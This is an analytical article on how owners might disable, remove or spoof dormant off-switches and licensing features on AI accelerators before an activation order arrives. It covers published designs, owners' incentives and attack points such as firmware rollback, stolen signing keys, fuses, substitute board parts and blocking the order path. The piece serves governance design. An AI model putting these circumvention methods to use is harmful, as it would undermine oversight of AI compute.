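# Tampering with Dormant AI Chip Governance Features Before Activation

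## What is a dormant governance feature, and what counts as tampering with it?

AI accelerators are the specialised processors, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, on which companies train and run large AI models. Because only a few firms design and make them, some researchers have proposed building governance features into the chips, meaning circuitry or firmware that lets an outside authority verify or restrict how the owner uses an accelerator. A dormant feature imposes no restriction until an authority sends an activation order, an authenticated instruction that makes the feature start to restrict or report. Pre-activation tampering means disabling, removing or imitating the feature while the owner has the chip and the feature is still dormant, so that no working feature is left for the order to activate.

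Suppose a company buys a chip with an inactive off-switch in year 0. In year 5, a government orders chips of this type to stop and gets no response. The government can infer little from the silence alone. The owner may have disabled the switch in year 2, but the switch may also have failed by itself, the factory may never have fitted a working one, or the order may never have arrived. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody has a reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips in unknown locations, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. Petrie instead proposes giving each chip a renewable licence, a time-limited signed permission that it needs to keep working. Such a chip stops if its licence isn't renewed, whereas a chip with a dormant switch keeps working if it receives no signal.

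Petrie's design, a fair example of what an off-switch would physically be, places thousands of small "security blocks" among the accelerator's computing circuits. Each block performs a minor but necessary job, such as routing data, and has a usage allowance that falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job and the whole computation goes wrong. A signed licence tops up the allowance. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

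As published, this switch is never dormant, because the allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers on, so the chip needs a licence from the first day. To make it dormant, a designer would have to add a setting that makes the blocks let everything through until the order arrives. Petrie does not discuss such a setting, but it would presumably give an owner one more thing to interfere with, and all the thousands of redundant blocks might depend on it.

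### The parts that protect a feature

Firmware is low-level software, stored on a device, that controls its hardware. If owners could load any firmware they liked, a governance feature in firmware would be of little use. Under secure boot, the chip checks at power-on that the manufacturer signed the firmware, and runs it only if the check succeeds. The manufacturer signs with a secret key, and the chip needs only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, count this signature check as the security advantage of firmware over ordinary software, which an owner can easily modify or replace.

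Secure boot alone does not stop an owner from going back to firmware from before the feature existed, because that firmware also carries a genuine signature. Rollback protection addresses this by having the chip store the lowest version number it will accept, which can only go up. The chip can store this number in one-time-programmable fuses (eFuses), which are memory bits that it can set once and never reset. Space in them may be limited, and Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, guesses that there are tens or hundreds of unused bits. Petrie also notes a weakness that matters for any feature with a long idle period. If the manufacturer signs and releases a faulty version, that version stays usable on every chip whose minimum version number has not yet been raised above it.

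The chip's root of trust is the hardware and keys that all these checks depend on. It also makes remote attestation possible, in which a device produces a signed statement of its identity and the software it has loaded. The chip collects information about itself, such as its firmware version, and signs it with a private key unique to that device. The manufacturer keeps the matching public key, so someone can check the statement remotely. The statement does not show whether a circuit that has been idle for five years would still work.

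### Absent, off, or permissive

People speak loosely of chips that "have" a governance feature, and the word hides three conditions that an activation order would meet very differently.

The feature may be absent, as it is from every accelerator made before the feature existed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that these chips will stay in service for a long transition even if all new ones carry the feature, and treats this as a real limitation, though not a fatal one. The feature is also absent from a chip that has yet to receive it, even if the hardware is ready. Petrie, for example, proposes to deliver a licensing scheme to already-sold chips as a firmware update. An owner who declines that update may well break a rule, but this is not tampering, because the feature has not been installed.

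The feature may be present on the chip with its restriction off. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton, 2026) describes the closest published design, a chip that can run at full speed and slow down only on demand. The mechanisms ration the chip's internal memory system, for example by shrinking the cache that its cores share. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting a single resource to an eighth lowered performance by up to 80%. The added circuitry came to fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops (one-bit storage cells), a negligible number on a GPU. The design requires cryptographic validation of any trigger from an outside authority. Its threat model allows for a human adversary with physical access to the chip, but assumes that this person cannot alter the on-chip hardware. That assumption is reasonable in a paper about how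 to throttle a chip, but it leaves out hardware tampering, which is the problem for a chip that spends five years in its owner's hands.

A dormant feature may also be running under a rule that permits everything. In the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" (flexHEG) that Petrie and Aarne describe, a separate processor monitors the accelerator and checks its activity against rules. An enclosure protects both from physical interference. The rules can change after deployment, but only if enough of the agreed parties approve. Nothing in the design prevents the first rule from allowing all workloads. The mechanism would then check workloads from the start, and a later order would only tighten the rule.

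A chip with the feature switched off looks the same from outside as a chip without it, since both run at full speed and show no sign of the feature in ordinary use. A permissive feature is easier to keep track of because part of the chip must keep handling data or checking rules, and a breakdown there is likely to disrupt normal work or leave a gap in the records. This comparison is an inference from the designs, none of which has been tested after five years of sitting idle.

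### Disabling, removing and spoofing

Disabling a feature leaves it in the chip but unable to act. An inspector who looks for the circuit will find it, and any trace of the tampering will be an alteration to the circuit or to something it depends on. Removing a feature takes it out altogether, either by detaching a component or by replacing the firmware with a version that lacks it. A missing component leaves a physical gap, and replaced firmware should show up as a wrong version number in an attestation, as long as the attestation has not been falsified. Petrie and Aarne expect that an attacker could separate a retrofitted component from the accelerator more easily than circuitry in the main chip.

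Spoofing targets the check rather than the feature, making the check report a working feature when there is none. The clearest example is a false location report. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that if someone extracts the private key a chip uses to identify itself, other chips can pass for that chip and report a false position. For a dormant feature, spoofing would matter mostly as a way to hide that the owner has already disabled or removed it. An owner who expects no checks while the feature is dormant has no need to spoof them.

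These differences matter because a check usually establishes less than people assume. Presence means the feature is physically or logically there, which is true even of a disabled feature. Integrity means it is unaltered from its approved design. Effect means it can still restrict the computation it was built to restrict, which even an unaltered circuit might not do if, say, the owner has found a way of computing that bypasses it. Two further conditions lie outside the feature. Reachability means a genuine activation order can still get to it; Ma and Forzani expect that both AI systems and people may try to intercept or block an outside trigger. Coverage means every chip that should carry the feature is accounted for. A loss of reachability is hard to classify as tampering. An owner who cuts a chip off so that no order can arrive has effectively disabled the feature, but many owners keep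 machines offline for ordinary security reasons, and the chip looks the same in both cases.

Accidental failure has the same result as deliberate disabling. A fault in most parts of a chip is soon noticed because it causes errors in the computation. A fault in a dormant circuit has no such effect, so faults could build up unnoticed for years (again an inference, since no published field data cover such circuits). One dead switch therefore does not prove that the owner tampered with it. It would be hard to explain a thousand dead switches in one data centre by chance if the same chips were in good order elsewhere, although a bad production batch could be the cause.

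After an order, the chip should have slowed or stopped, so the authority knows when to start looking for tampering, whereas before the order the chip works normally and there is no particular date to check. The timing also affects how strong the protection has to be. Petrie and Aarne distinguish tamper-evident enclosures, where interference leaves a trace an inspector can find, from tamper-responsive ones, which react to interference (in their design, by permanently disabling the accelerator). They argue that evidence is enough to verify what a chip has done. To guarantee what it will do, they want the response as well, because otherwise the owner could promise to comply and later break the mechanism openly. A dormant off-switch is a guarantee about future behavior, so by their reasoning it needs a tamper-responsive enclosure.

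### Why the feature would sit idle for years

Governance features stay dormant for long periods because chips change slowly. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and 4 years to reach adequate hardware security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, cites the rest of that estimate, a further 4 years for sufficiently wide deployment. Other authors give roughly similar figures, though shorter ones for features added to existing chips. The longest figure here comes from *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting essay that counts from early 2026 and assumes ample funding and willing chipmakers. Some of the totals below are simple sums.

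| Estimate | Development | Spread through the stock of chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, with the deployment time that Ansari cites | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years |
| Petrie and Aarne, feature inside the accelerator | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, new chips | at least 2 years | over 1 year | over 3 years |
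| The same work, add-on to existing chips | 1–2 years | 1 year | 2–3 years |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, tamper-proof chips | 3–7 years | 3–5 years | 6–12 years |

The deployment columns do not all measure the same thing. Petrie and Aarne, relying on an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, count the time until the previous generation of accelerators is no longer useful for frontier AI development. The older chips may still exist at that point.

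The feature sits idle for years because deployment takes time. Suppose an authority sees no point in issuing an order until most of the stock carries the feature, which takes four years. Chips sold during the rollout then wait between zero and four years, depending on when they were sold. If sales are steady, the average wait is two years when an order first makes sense. It is somewhat shorter if sales are growing, because more of the chips are recent. Any political delay adds to the wait.

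If a chip generation loses its frontier value 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears, and successors appear every one to two years, as the forecasting essay estimates for Nvidia, then a chip is useful for frontier work for only about 3.7 to 5.9 years after launch. The chip in the opening case would be near the end of that period when the order came, though it could still do a lot of other work.

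Some of the idleness would also be deliberate. The CNAS report says that once governments have mandated the features, "they need not be used immediately". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) argues that researchers cannot know today which policies will turn out to be desirable, and that lead times are too long to wait and see, so it favours building tools that governments can later choose whether to use. The argument is sensible, but it assumes that an unused tool will still be available when it is needed. Dormancy is also optional. The CNAS report suggests putting an early form of operating licence on some exported chips in the short term, and a licence that applies from the day of sale leaves no idle period.

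### Features that owners want on

Chips with dormant functions are already ordinary commercial products. Intel On Demand lets buyers of certain server processors pay after purchase to activate functions already built into the chip. Some chip firms also offer "operating licenses" that let them deactivate certain features remotely, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). Engineers have therefore largely solved the problem of activating a feature in the field with a signed instruction.

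A commercial buyer, though, wants the dormant function on, and the seller worries that the buyer will get it without paying, whereas the owner of a chip with a governance feature may want the function to stay off for good. In the comments under *Thoughts on software-defined silicon* (2022), on the Linux news site LWN, one reader recalled running a three-core AMD processor for twelve years with its disabled fourth core switched back on. That is only one anecdote, but it shows the usual direction of tampering, which is to turn a function on.

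A digital signature protects a commercial activation scheme well because the threat there is a forged activation. For a dormant off-switch, a signature still blocks false orders, but it can't make a dead circuit respond to a genuine one. Commercial buyers also reveal faults, because they will tell the seller the same day if a function they have paid for fails to come on. Nobody at the data centre has a similar reason to report that an off-switch has stopped working.

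### What current chips contain

Nvidia publishes little about the security of its data-centre chips. The fullest statement Petrie found is in the product brief for the H100 NVL, an accelerator from the generation announced in 2022. According to the brief, a security device authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU can start, and provides rollback protection and key revocation. Petrie infers that the H100 has the features most necessary for a licensing scheme, but notes that nobody outside Nvidia knows how much secure memory is left for recording used licences. The H100 also holds its own private key, which attestation requires. It is unclear how well Nvidia has secured that key, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that existing chips would probably not withstand attacks by the most capable states. The H100 also has counters for operations,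 memory accesses and power consumption, but Ansari observes that they were designed for debugging and that firmware can reach them.

Someone could build an off-switch on these security features, but they are not evidence that a dormant one exists, and Nvidia denies that its chips contain kill switches. In the terms used above, the H100's off-switch is absent on the public evidence, though a signed firmware update might add one. The 2024 CNAS report concluded that AI chips at the time had some, but not all, components of its proposed architecture.

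More recent material does not change the picture much. The forecasting essay reports that Nvidia seems to offer location verification as an option. This function, the company's Fleet Intelligence monitoring software and the US bill known as the Chip Security Act all concern tracking the location and state of chips, not switching them off. The sources disagree about prototypes. Ansari, writing in April 2026, rates on-chip metering as still in need of research and cites an earlier finding that no functional prototypes exist. The essay mentions a successful demonstration of an early flexHEG prototype in November 2024 but adds that the work has since stalled. Both can be right if the demonstration fell well short of a working product, and neither describes anyone putting such a mechanism into accelerators on sale. Less public information is available about the generations after the H100, so newer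 chips may contain more than Nvidia has described.

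## Why would an owner tamper before any activation order?

As far as the public evidence goes, no owner has yet held an AI chip with a dormant off-switch, so nobody can observe what owners do with one. It is still possible to work out the motive from costs and benefits, and to compare the result with how buyers and smugglers have treated tracking devices and suspected shutdown functions. For a single chip, tampering pays when

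q × s × L > c + d × P

Here q is the chance that an activation order comes during the chip's life, s is the chance that the tampering works, and L is what the owner loses if the feature operates. The cost of tampering per chip is c, the chance that someone catches the owner first is d, and the penalty is P.

This example uses illustrative numbers, not estimates: L = $30,000, q = 0.1, s = 0.8, c = $500 and P = $30,000. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.8 × $30,000 = $2,400, or $1,900 after subtracting the $500 cost. The owner comes out ahead on average if the chance of detection is below $1,900 / $30,000, or about 6.3%.

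| Change from the example | Expected gain | Tampering pays if d is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,400 | 6.3% |
| q = 0.02 | $480 | never pays |
| q = 0.5 | $12,000 | 38% |
| s = 0.4 | $1,200 | 2.3% |
| L = $10,000 | $800 | 1.0% |
| c = $3,000 | $2,400 | never pays |
| P = $300,000 | $2,400 | 0.6% |

The formula lets the owner keep the benefit even after detection. If an inspector who finds the tampering also has the feature restored, the break-even in the original example falls a little, to 5.9%. If nobody ever checks, d is zero, and tampering pays whenever q is above about 2.1%. (How often an inspector would have to check to reach a given d is a separate problem.)

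L is harder to estimate than a purchase price. Old chips can stay valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, from October 2026, reports that servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. An order that stopped many chips at once would also make the remaining ones scarcer, so L could well be higher if the order comes than it looks today. But a cloud company that would obey the order anyway has almost nothing to gain from disabling the switch. L should therefore count only the computing that an owner could hide or would be willing to defend openly.

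The cost per chip, c, is lower for large owners because they spread the one-time cost of finding a method over more chips. Suppose the method costs $3 million to develop and $200 per chip to apply. An owner of 10,000 chips then pays $500 a chip, as in the example, but an owner of 1,000 pays $3,200, which is more than the expected gain. With these numbers, an owner with fewer than about 1,360 chips would have no financial reason to tamper, even with no risk of detection. That threshold would fall if someone sold the method, or if a flaw in the firmware made it free.

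### Before the order or after it

An owner has reason to tamper early only if it is better than both waiting for an order and never tampering. While the feature is dormant, the owner has time and privacy, and an owner who fails on a spare chip loses one chip and alerts nobody. After an order, the machines have already stopped, and the authority is looking for any still running. But if the order never comes, an owner who waited has spent nothing and taken no risk.

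Suppose that an attack after an order works only 30% of the time, saves $20,000 because the chip has already sat idle for a while, and is detected 10% of the time. Attacking then is worth 0.3 × $20,000 − $500 − 0.1 × $30,000 = $2,500. The chance of an order is only 10%, so waiting is worth $250 at the outset. Early tampering is better if d is below 5.5%, close to the original 6.3%. But if a late attack works 70% of the time and saves $27,000, waiting is worth $1,540, and early tampering is better only if d is below 1.2%. So if owners can easily defeat a feature after activation, they may well leave it intact until then, and finding it intact on activation day should give the authority little reassurance.

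Early tampering has another drawback. The owner can't send the chip a genuine order, so they can't fully test how it would respond to one, and their estimate of s is partly a guess.

As a middle course, the owner can develop a method on a few spare chips, leave the rest alone, and apply it when an order starts to look likely. The owner then spends the $3 million but not yet the $200 per chip, and an inspector who examined the working chips would find nothing wrong. This requires some warning, which political decisions usually give, though an emergency order would give less. US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, the chip-tracking bill, in May 2025. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes it as still a proposal in early December 2026, about nineteen months later. If an owner's estimate of q rises from 0.1 to 0.5 during a debate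 of that length, the break-even chance of detection rises from 6.3% to 38%. Tampering would therefore probably cluster in the months before an order, and checks would be most useful then, although this is an inference with no history to test it on.

Two sensible owners could easily differ by a factor of ten about the current value of q, because the proposals in Washington give only a rough guide. The Chip Security Act would only track chips, but according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), one of its sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, plans a stricter bill for next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before going online. Policy can also loosen. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argues that location checks make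 sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that this concern "may not exist for much longer".

### Which owners have most to gain

Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers, and the terms of the inequality look different for each.

Commercial actors want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. In Ansari's account, they mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks rather than alter the silicon, and chipmakers can in principle fix those weaknesses with techniques they already have. Tampering with a dormant off-switch would let a firm keep earning revenue from a chip that should have stopped. Such firms also have a lot to lose, since courts can reach their assets and they need to buy more chips. The main worry is a firmware flaw, because it would make c close to zero for every chip at once.

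The next tier consists of well-resourced non-state actors in permissive jurisdictions. Ansari expects them to be able to carry out physical attacks on selected chips with openly sold equipment. Holders of smuggled chips probably belong in this tier, and their case is worrying. They are likely targets for an order, so q is high. Their chips are difficult to replace, so L is also high. They are already liable for the smuggling, so tampering may add little to the penalty. If P is near zero, only q, s, L and c matter, and in the example tampering is worthwhile at any q above 2.1%.

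States are the top tier of potential tamperers. A state could gain a working AI programme while its rivals' chips stopped working, and O'Gara and colleagues likewise expect the potential power of large-scale AI models to give some actors a strong incentive to evade the mechanisms. An ordinary fine would do little to deter a state from tampering with chips on its own territory, where it can also keep inspectors out. Ansari argues that states with specialised laboratories could alter individual chips, but that altering thousands is economically implausible. Ansari sees more danger in supply-chain sabotage that affects a whole production run.

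Ansari may be too quick here, at least for dormant features. A government preparing for a confrontation might put q at 0.9, which makes the expected gain in the example $21,600 a chip, enough to pay for a good deal of laboratory work. Dormancy also gives the owner time to do that work. A laboratory that could treat ten chips a day would get through 12,500 in five years, at 250 working days a year. O'Gara and colleagues put the scale of frontier training at more than 100,000 H100s, so 12,500 chips would be only about an eighth of one such cluster. That is far too few to match the frontier but might be plenty for a military project of moderate size.

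Ansari uses the three tiers to derive a standard that falls short of perfect security. Circumvention should be more expensive than compliance for commercial and non-state actors, and attacks by states should leave evidence that an inspector can find later. In the inequality, this means raising c for the lower tiers and d for states. But raising d achieves little unless the state faces consequences when its tampering is discovered.

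### What buyers have done so far

Some people who handle AI servers remove monitoring devices. According to *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), a Reuters report in The Nation Thailand, US authorities secretly put location trackers in selected shipments they suspected were heading for China. One 2024 shipment had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. One source had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro machines. SiliconANGLE (2025), also drawing on Reuters, adds that smugglers had begun to check shipments routinely. This is only partial evidence about dormant features, because a tracker in the packaging is easy to remove and already active, and the people removing it were resellers with a crime to hide. It does show that they looked for a hidden device before it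 had done them any visible harm.

Nvidia designed its H20 accelerator to comply with US export restrictions on China. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington allowed sales to resume, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, along with supporting documents. According to the regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), unnamed US experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were already "mature". The translated statement does not claim that anyone had found a shutdown circuit in an H20. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, linked the summons to the US bills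 on location tracking.

Nvidia denied it at once and soon afterwards published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." The denial is categorical, but Nvidia has a commercial interest in making it. Suspicion about tracking also had some basis. Transformer quotes James Petrie as finding in Nvidia's documentation that the key needed for location checks is already embedded in the processors, and it describes the tracking features as dormant. It also points out that location checks need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, so Nvidia's denial and Petrie's finding can both be true.

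Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that within two weeks of the summons, Beijing was urging companies to avoid the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work. This shows that a major buyer looks for such features and will act on a suspicion, though it isn't evidence of tampering. A chip with an openly mandated off-switch would surely get closer attention. The episode also points to an option that the inequality leaves out, which is not buying the chip. That option is attractive when a domestic product is nearly as good, as may have been the case with the H20. Tampering becomes more tempting when the foreign chip is far better than anything else the buyer can get.

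Nvidia has since moved towards tracking. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described its location check as optional software that customers would install themselves. A year later, CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the company would require some overseas cloud providers to run its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies what chips they have and where, and would check sites after delivery. These measures raise the chance of catching an owner who moves or swaps chips, but they were not designed to detect a disabled off-switch in a chip that has stayed in place.

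### Reasons other than evasion

An owner may want to remove the feature without intending to break any rule. The most obvious reason is security. If a signed message can stop a chip, anyone who steals the signing key can stop it too. Nvidia calls kill switches a gift to hackers and a single point of failure. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It also lists places where its GPUs are used, including CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems. That list overstates the case against a switch confined to AI accelerators, since O'Gara and colleagues estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips made in 2023. But hospitals and power companies also rent computing from data centres, so the risk remains.

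To include reliability in the inequality, let f be the chance that the feature wrongly stops the chip, through a fault or a stolen key. An owner who would obey every genuine order gains from tampering only by preventing these false stops, so tampering pays when f × s × L > c + d × P. With the example's numbers and no checks, this happens when f exceeds about 2.1%. An unreliable feature therefore gives even law-abiding owners a reason to disable it, which designers can remove by bringing f well below that level.

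Unlike a technical objection, an objection based on sovereignty can't be resolved by better engineering. Ansari observes that remote disablement would concentrate control over critical infrastructure in a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual comparison, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of its member states and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. A government that relies on foreign accelerators for its hospitals or army has a serious reason to object to remote disablement, even if it has no plans to train a dangerous model.

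Buyers may also distrust the government that would give the order. The US government blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, though the chip had not changed. A customer who had bought lawfully could reasonably wonder whether the next reversal would affect chips already installed. Ansari cites warnings that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse such tools. O'Gara and colleagues add that owners fear leaks of trade secrets and surveillance of legitimate work.

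These motives make an owner's resistance understandable, but secret tampering is still harmful because it disables the switch whatever the motive. The motive may affect how the owner resists. An owner worried about reliability has some reason to object openly, refuse the purchase or ask for an exemption. Such a worry is a less likely reason for spoofing a check, though a frightened firm facing a large penalty might do that too.

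### Designs that change the balance

A tamper-responsive enclosure can deter an owner even when nobody inspects. If each attempt carries a 10% chance of destroying a $30,000 chip, that adds $3,000 to the expected cost, which is more than the expected gain of $2,400. It also makes practising on spare chips expensive. But such an enclosure is hard to build. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the obstacles for AI hardware, including the heavy cooling and the fast links between chips that have to pass through the enclosure. An enclosure that sometimes destroys a chip by mistake also raises f, which gives an honest owner more reason to remove the enclosure. A design that is only tamper-evident avoids that problem, but it deters owners only when someone inspects the chips.

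Petrie's thousands of security blocks are meant to raise c by making the attacker defeat many circuits. Ansari doubts that such small blocks have enough room for protection against physical attack, given how much space that protection takes up in smartcards and payment terminals. A single enclosed processor, as in flexHEG, can have much stronger defences, but an owner who gets past them has no other circuits to defeat. With either design, c stays high only if defeating one chip does not make the next one easy to defeat.

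What the feature does when it receives no signal matters at least as much. Blocking the order to a dormant switch is cheaper than altering the chip and easy to reverse. One reader commenting on *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) similarly argued that a remote control in a data centre that blocks outside connections would either do nothing or disable the chip altogether. A renewable licence disables the chip unless it is renewed, but it also lets the owner test an attack by letting the licence lapse on one spare chip and seeing whether the chip keeps running.

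Designers can also reduce L by making the restriction milder. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a GPU whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its performance, which is nearly a total loss for the owner. If a feature halved the loss to $15,000, the break-even chance of detection would fall from 6.3% to 2.3%, but the authority would have a weaker restriction.

Shared control affects both q and distrust. Ansari mentions proposals, not yet designed in detail, that would require several independent jurisdictions to agree before anyone could disable a chip. No single government could then disable a buyer's chips, which partly answers the sovereignty objection. A group of governments would also take longer to agree, and their negotiations would give owners more warning of an order.

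Finally, the owner could benefit from keeping the feature intact. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring might let chipmakers sell to countries that export controls would otherwise exclude. If continued access to new chips depended on an intact feature, an owner caught tampering could lose far more than the amount of a fine. If the total loss were $300,000 per chip, even a 1% chance of detection would deter the owner in the example.

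## Where in the chip and its server can the feature be lost?

The cost of tampering depends largely on which part the owner attacks. Some parts are identical on every chip, so an owner who finds one flaw can exploit it on all of them and share it with others. Attacking other parts requires repeating delicate physical work on each chip. In the earlier example, the $3 million was the one-off cost of finding a method and the $200 was the cost of applying it to each chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) prioritizes stopping attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips.

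Nobody has published an examination of a tampered dormant feature, so the last column of this table is partly inference.

| Place | How far one success spreads | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Every chip that accepts the same flawed version | A wrong version number, if the chip reports it honestly |
| Configuration fuses | One chip, or a whole batch if the factory set them wrongly | Permanent, since fuses don't reset |
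| Security chip or board part | One server at a time, but the work is easy to repeat | A missing, swapped or disconnected part |
| Circuits on the die | One chip, unless all the circuits share a design flaw | Microscopic damage |
| Keys | One chip for its own key, every chip for the authority's key | Often none, because a copied key still works |
| Path of the order | A whole data centre | None on the chip |

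### Firmware

A feature that exists only in firmware disappears when the owner loads firmware without it. Rollback protection blocks old versions only after someone has raised the chip's minimum version number. The factory can do that on new chips, but on chips already sold the owner decides whether to do it, so Petrie wants proof that the number has gone up. An owner who never raises it can go back to the old firmware at any time while the feature is dormant, and doesn't have to alter anything before then.

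A stolen signing key is worse than a flawed firmware version, because whoever holds it can make altered firmware that every chip treats as genuine. An employee of the chipmaker could do similar damage by secretly introducing a modified version. Petrie and Aarne add that a physical attack can make an unprotected chip accept unsigned firmware, although designers can have the chip repeat the signature check to catch errors the attack causes.

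The reported version number should reveal that firmware has been swapped, but the firmware helps produce that report. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that malicious firmware might hide its own alterations, though they expect attestation to catch cruder attempts. The factory often writes the chip's first instructions into permanent memory. This prevents owners from rewriting them electronically, but it also prevents the manufacturer from correcting faults in them, as happened with Apple's chips.

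Of the remedies Baker and colleagues list, a hardware counter may suit a dormant feature best. The counter only goes up, and it advances on every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. If an owner swapped the firmware in year 2 and restored it before an inspection in year 5, the inspector would find the approved version installed, but the higher count would show that the chip had run without it. The counter must be built into the silicon, so it can't be added to chips already sold.

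### Configuration fuses

Fuses hold settings that the firmware relies on, such as the minimum version number and, in some designs, the chip's identity number. A fuse might also record whether a dormant feature is available. If blowing the fuse disables the feature, one change removes it permanently but also leaves permanent evidence. If blowing it enables the feature, the owner can't easily reverse the setting, but a factory that skipped the step would ship a whole batch without a working feature. Petrie's embedded off-switch avoids a similar risk by hardwiring the authority's public key into the circuit, so that nobody can set it wrongly after manufacture, by accident or on purpose.

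Writing a fuse-like bit also needs a high-voltage supply from outside the security block, and Petrie notes that an attacker might disable that supply. If an activation order took effect by writing a fuse, an owner could block it by disabling the supply, without touching the feature or the fuse. An inspector who read the fuse would then find the value expected of a dormant chip.

Writing bits regularly would expose a disabled supply. One of Petrie's variants writes a bit for each daily licence, and 2,000 bits are enough for five years. If the block refused to run after a failed write, the owner could not disable the supply without stopping the chip.

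### A security chip or board part

Governance features could also sit on the circuit board or elsewhere in the server. Petrie and Aarne consider the server management module, a plug-in card that already has access to information such as power use. Operators can replace the card without replacing the motherboard, so a feature on it is easy to add to existing servers and just as easy to remove. Because the card is not on the main data path, its readings are easier to falsify, and the accelerators could presumably keep computing if the card stopped enforcing anything.

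The network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster, is harder to do without. In Petrie and Aarne's preferred design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through the governance processor, so an owner who removes that part also cuts the accelerator off. But a substitute part might restore the connection. Amazon already uses another manufacturer's network controllers in some of its Nvidia systems.

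The designer can guard against substitutes by making the accelerator depend on the protected part. For example, a key derived from a sealed enclosure could decrypt firmware that the accelerator needs, and tampering with the enclosure would destroy the key. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated adversary, because one working copy of the firmware, perhaps leaked by a single rogue employee, would unlock every device, however difficult each server was to attack.

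Someone with a record of what the server contained can see that a part is missing and may notice an unfamiliar substitute. Even if the right part is there, it may not be connected. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of a decoy root of trust with no working connection to the rest of the chip. An owner might also divert accelerators before anyone fits the part. That is harder when the governance processor is on the accelerator's own die, because the factory makes both in the same process.

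### Circuits on the die

Signals that stay inside the main chip are much harder to alter. Petrie's embedded off-switch relies on this, and is spread over thousands of blocks so that it doesn't depend on any single circuit. Each block independently keeps a usage allowance, which starts at zero, falls with every operation and rises only with a signed licence. To get a licence, the block generates a random number, called a nonce, which the owner passes to the authority. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key. The block checks the signature with the authority's public key before it raises the allowance.

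The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Petrie assumes 36 trillion past licences, roughly what a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use in five years at two licences per block per day. The chance that a new nonce matches one of those is about 10⁻²⁵.

Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The rest of the block is small, so Petrie puts the total at under 40,000 transistors per block. At that size, 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of the die.

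A block can control a very simple job, such as sending a data packet left or right according to the first bit of its address. Designers would put the transistors for that job right next to the security circuit, so that an attempt to alter one could easily break the other. They would also have to ensure that every route through the chip passes several blocks, because otherwise an owner could run workloads that use only unguarded routes.

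Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so an owner who unlocked a handful would not defeat that aim. The paper's main adversary is a well-funded non-state group, such as a secret project with $1 billion. Spread over 10,000 chips, that budget is $100,000 per chip, which is more than an H100 costs. But each chip has 10,000 blocks, so the attacker would have only $10 per block, which is very little for precise physical work. Petrie says in one place that the attacker must defeat every block and in another that a majority would be enough. The number needed presumably depends on how much damage a chip can tolerate and still be useful.

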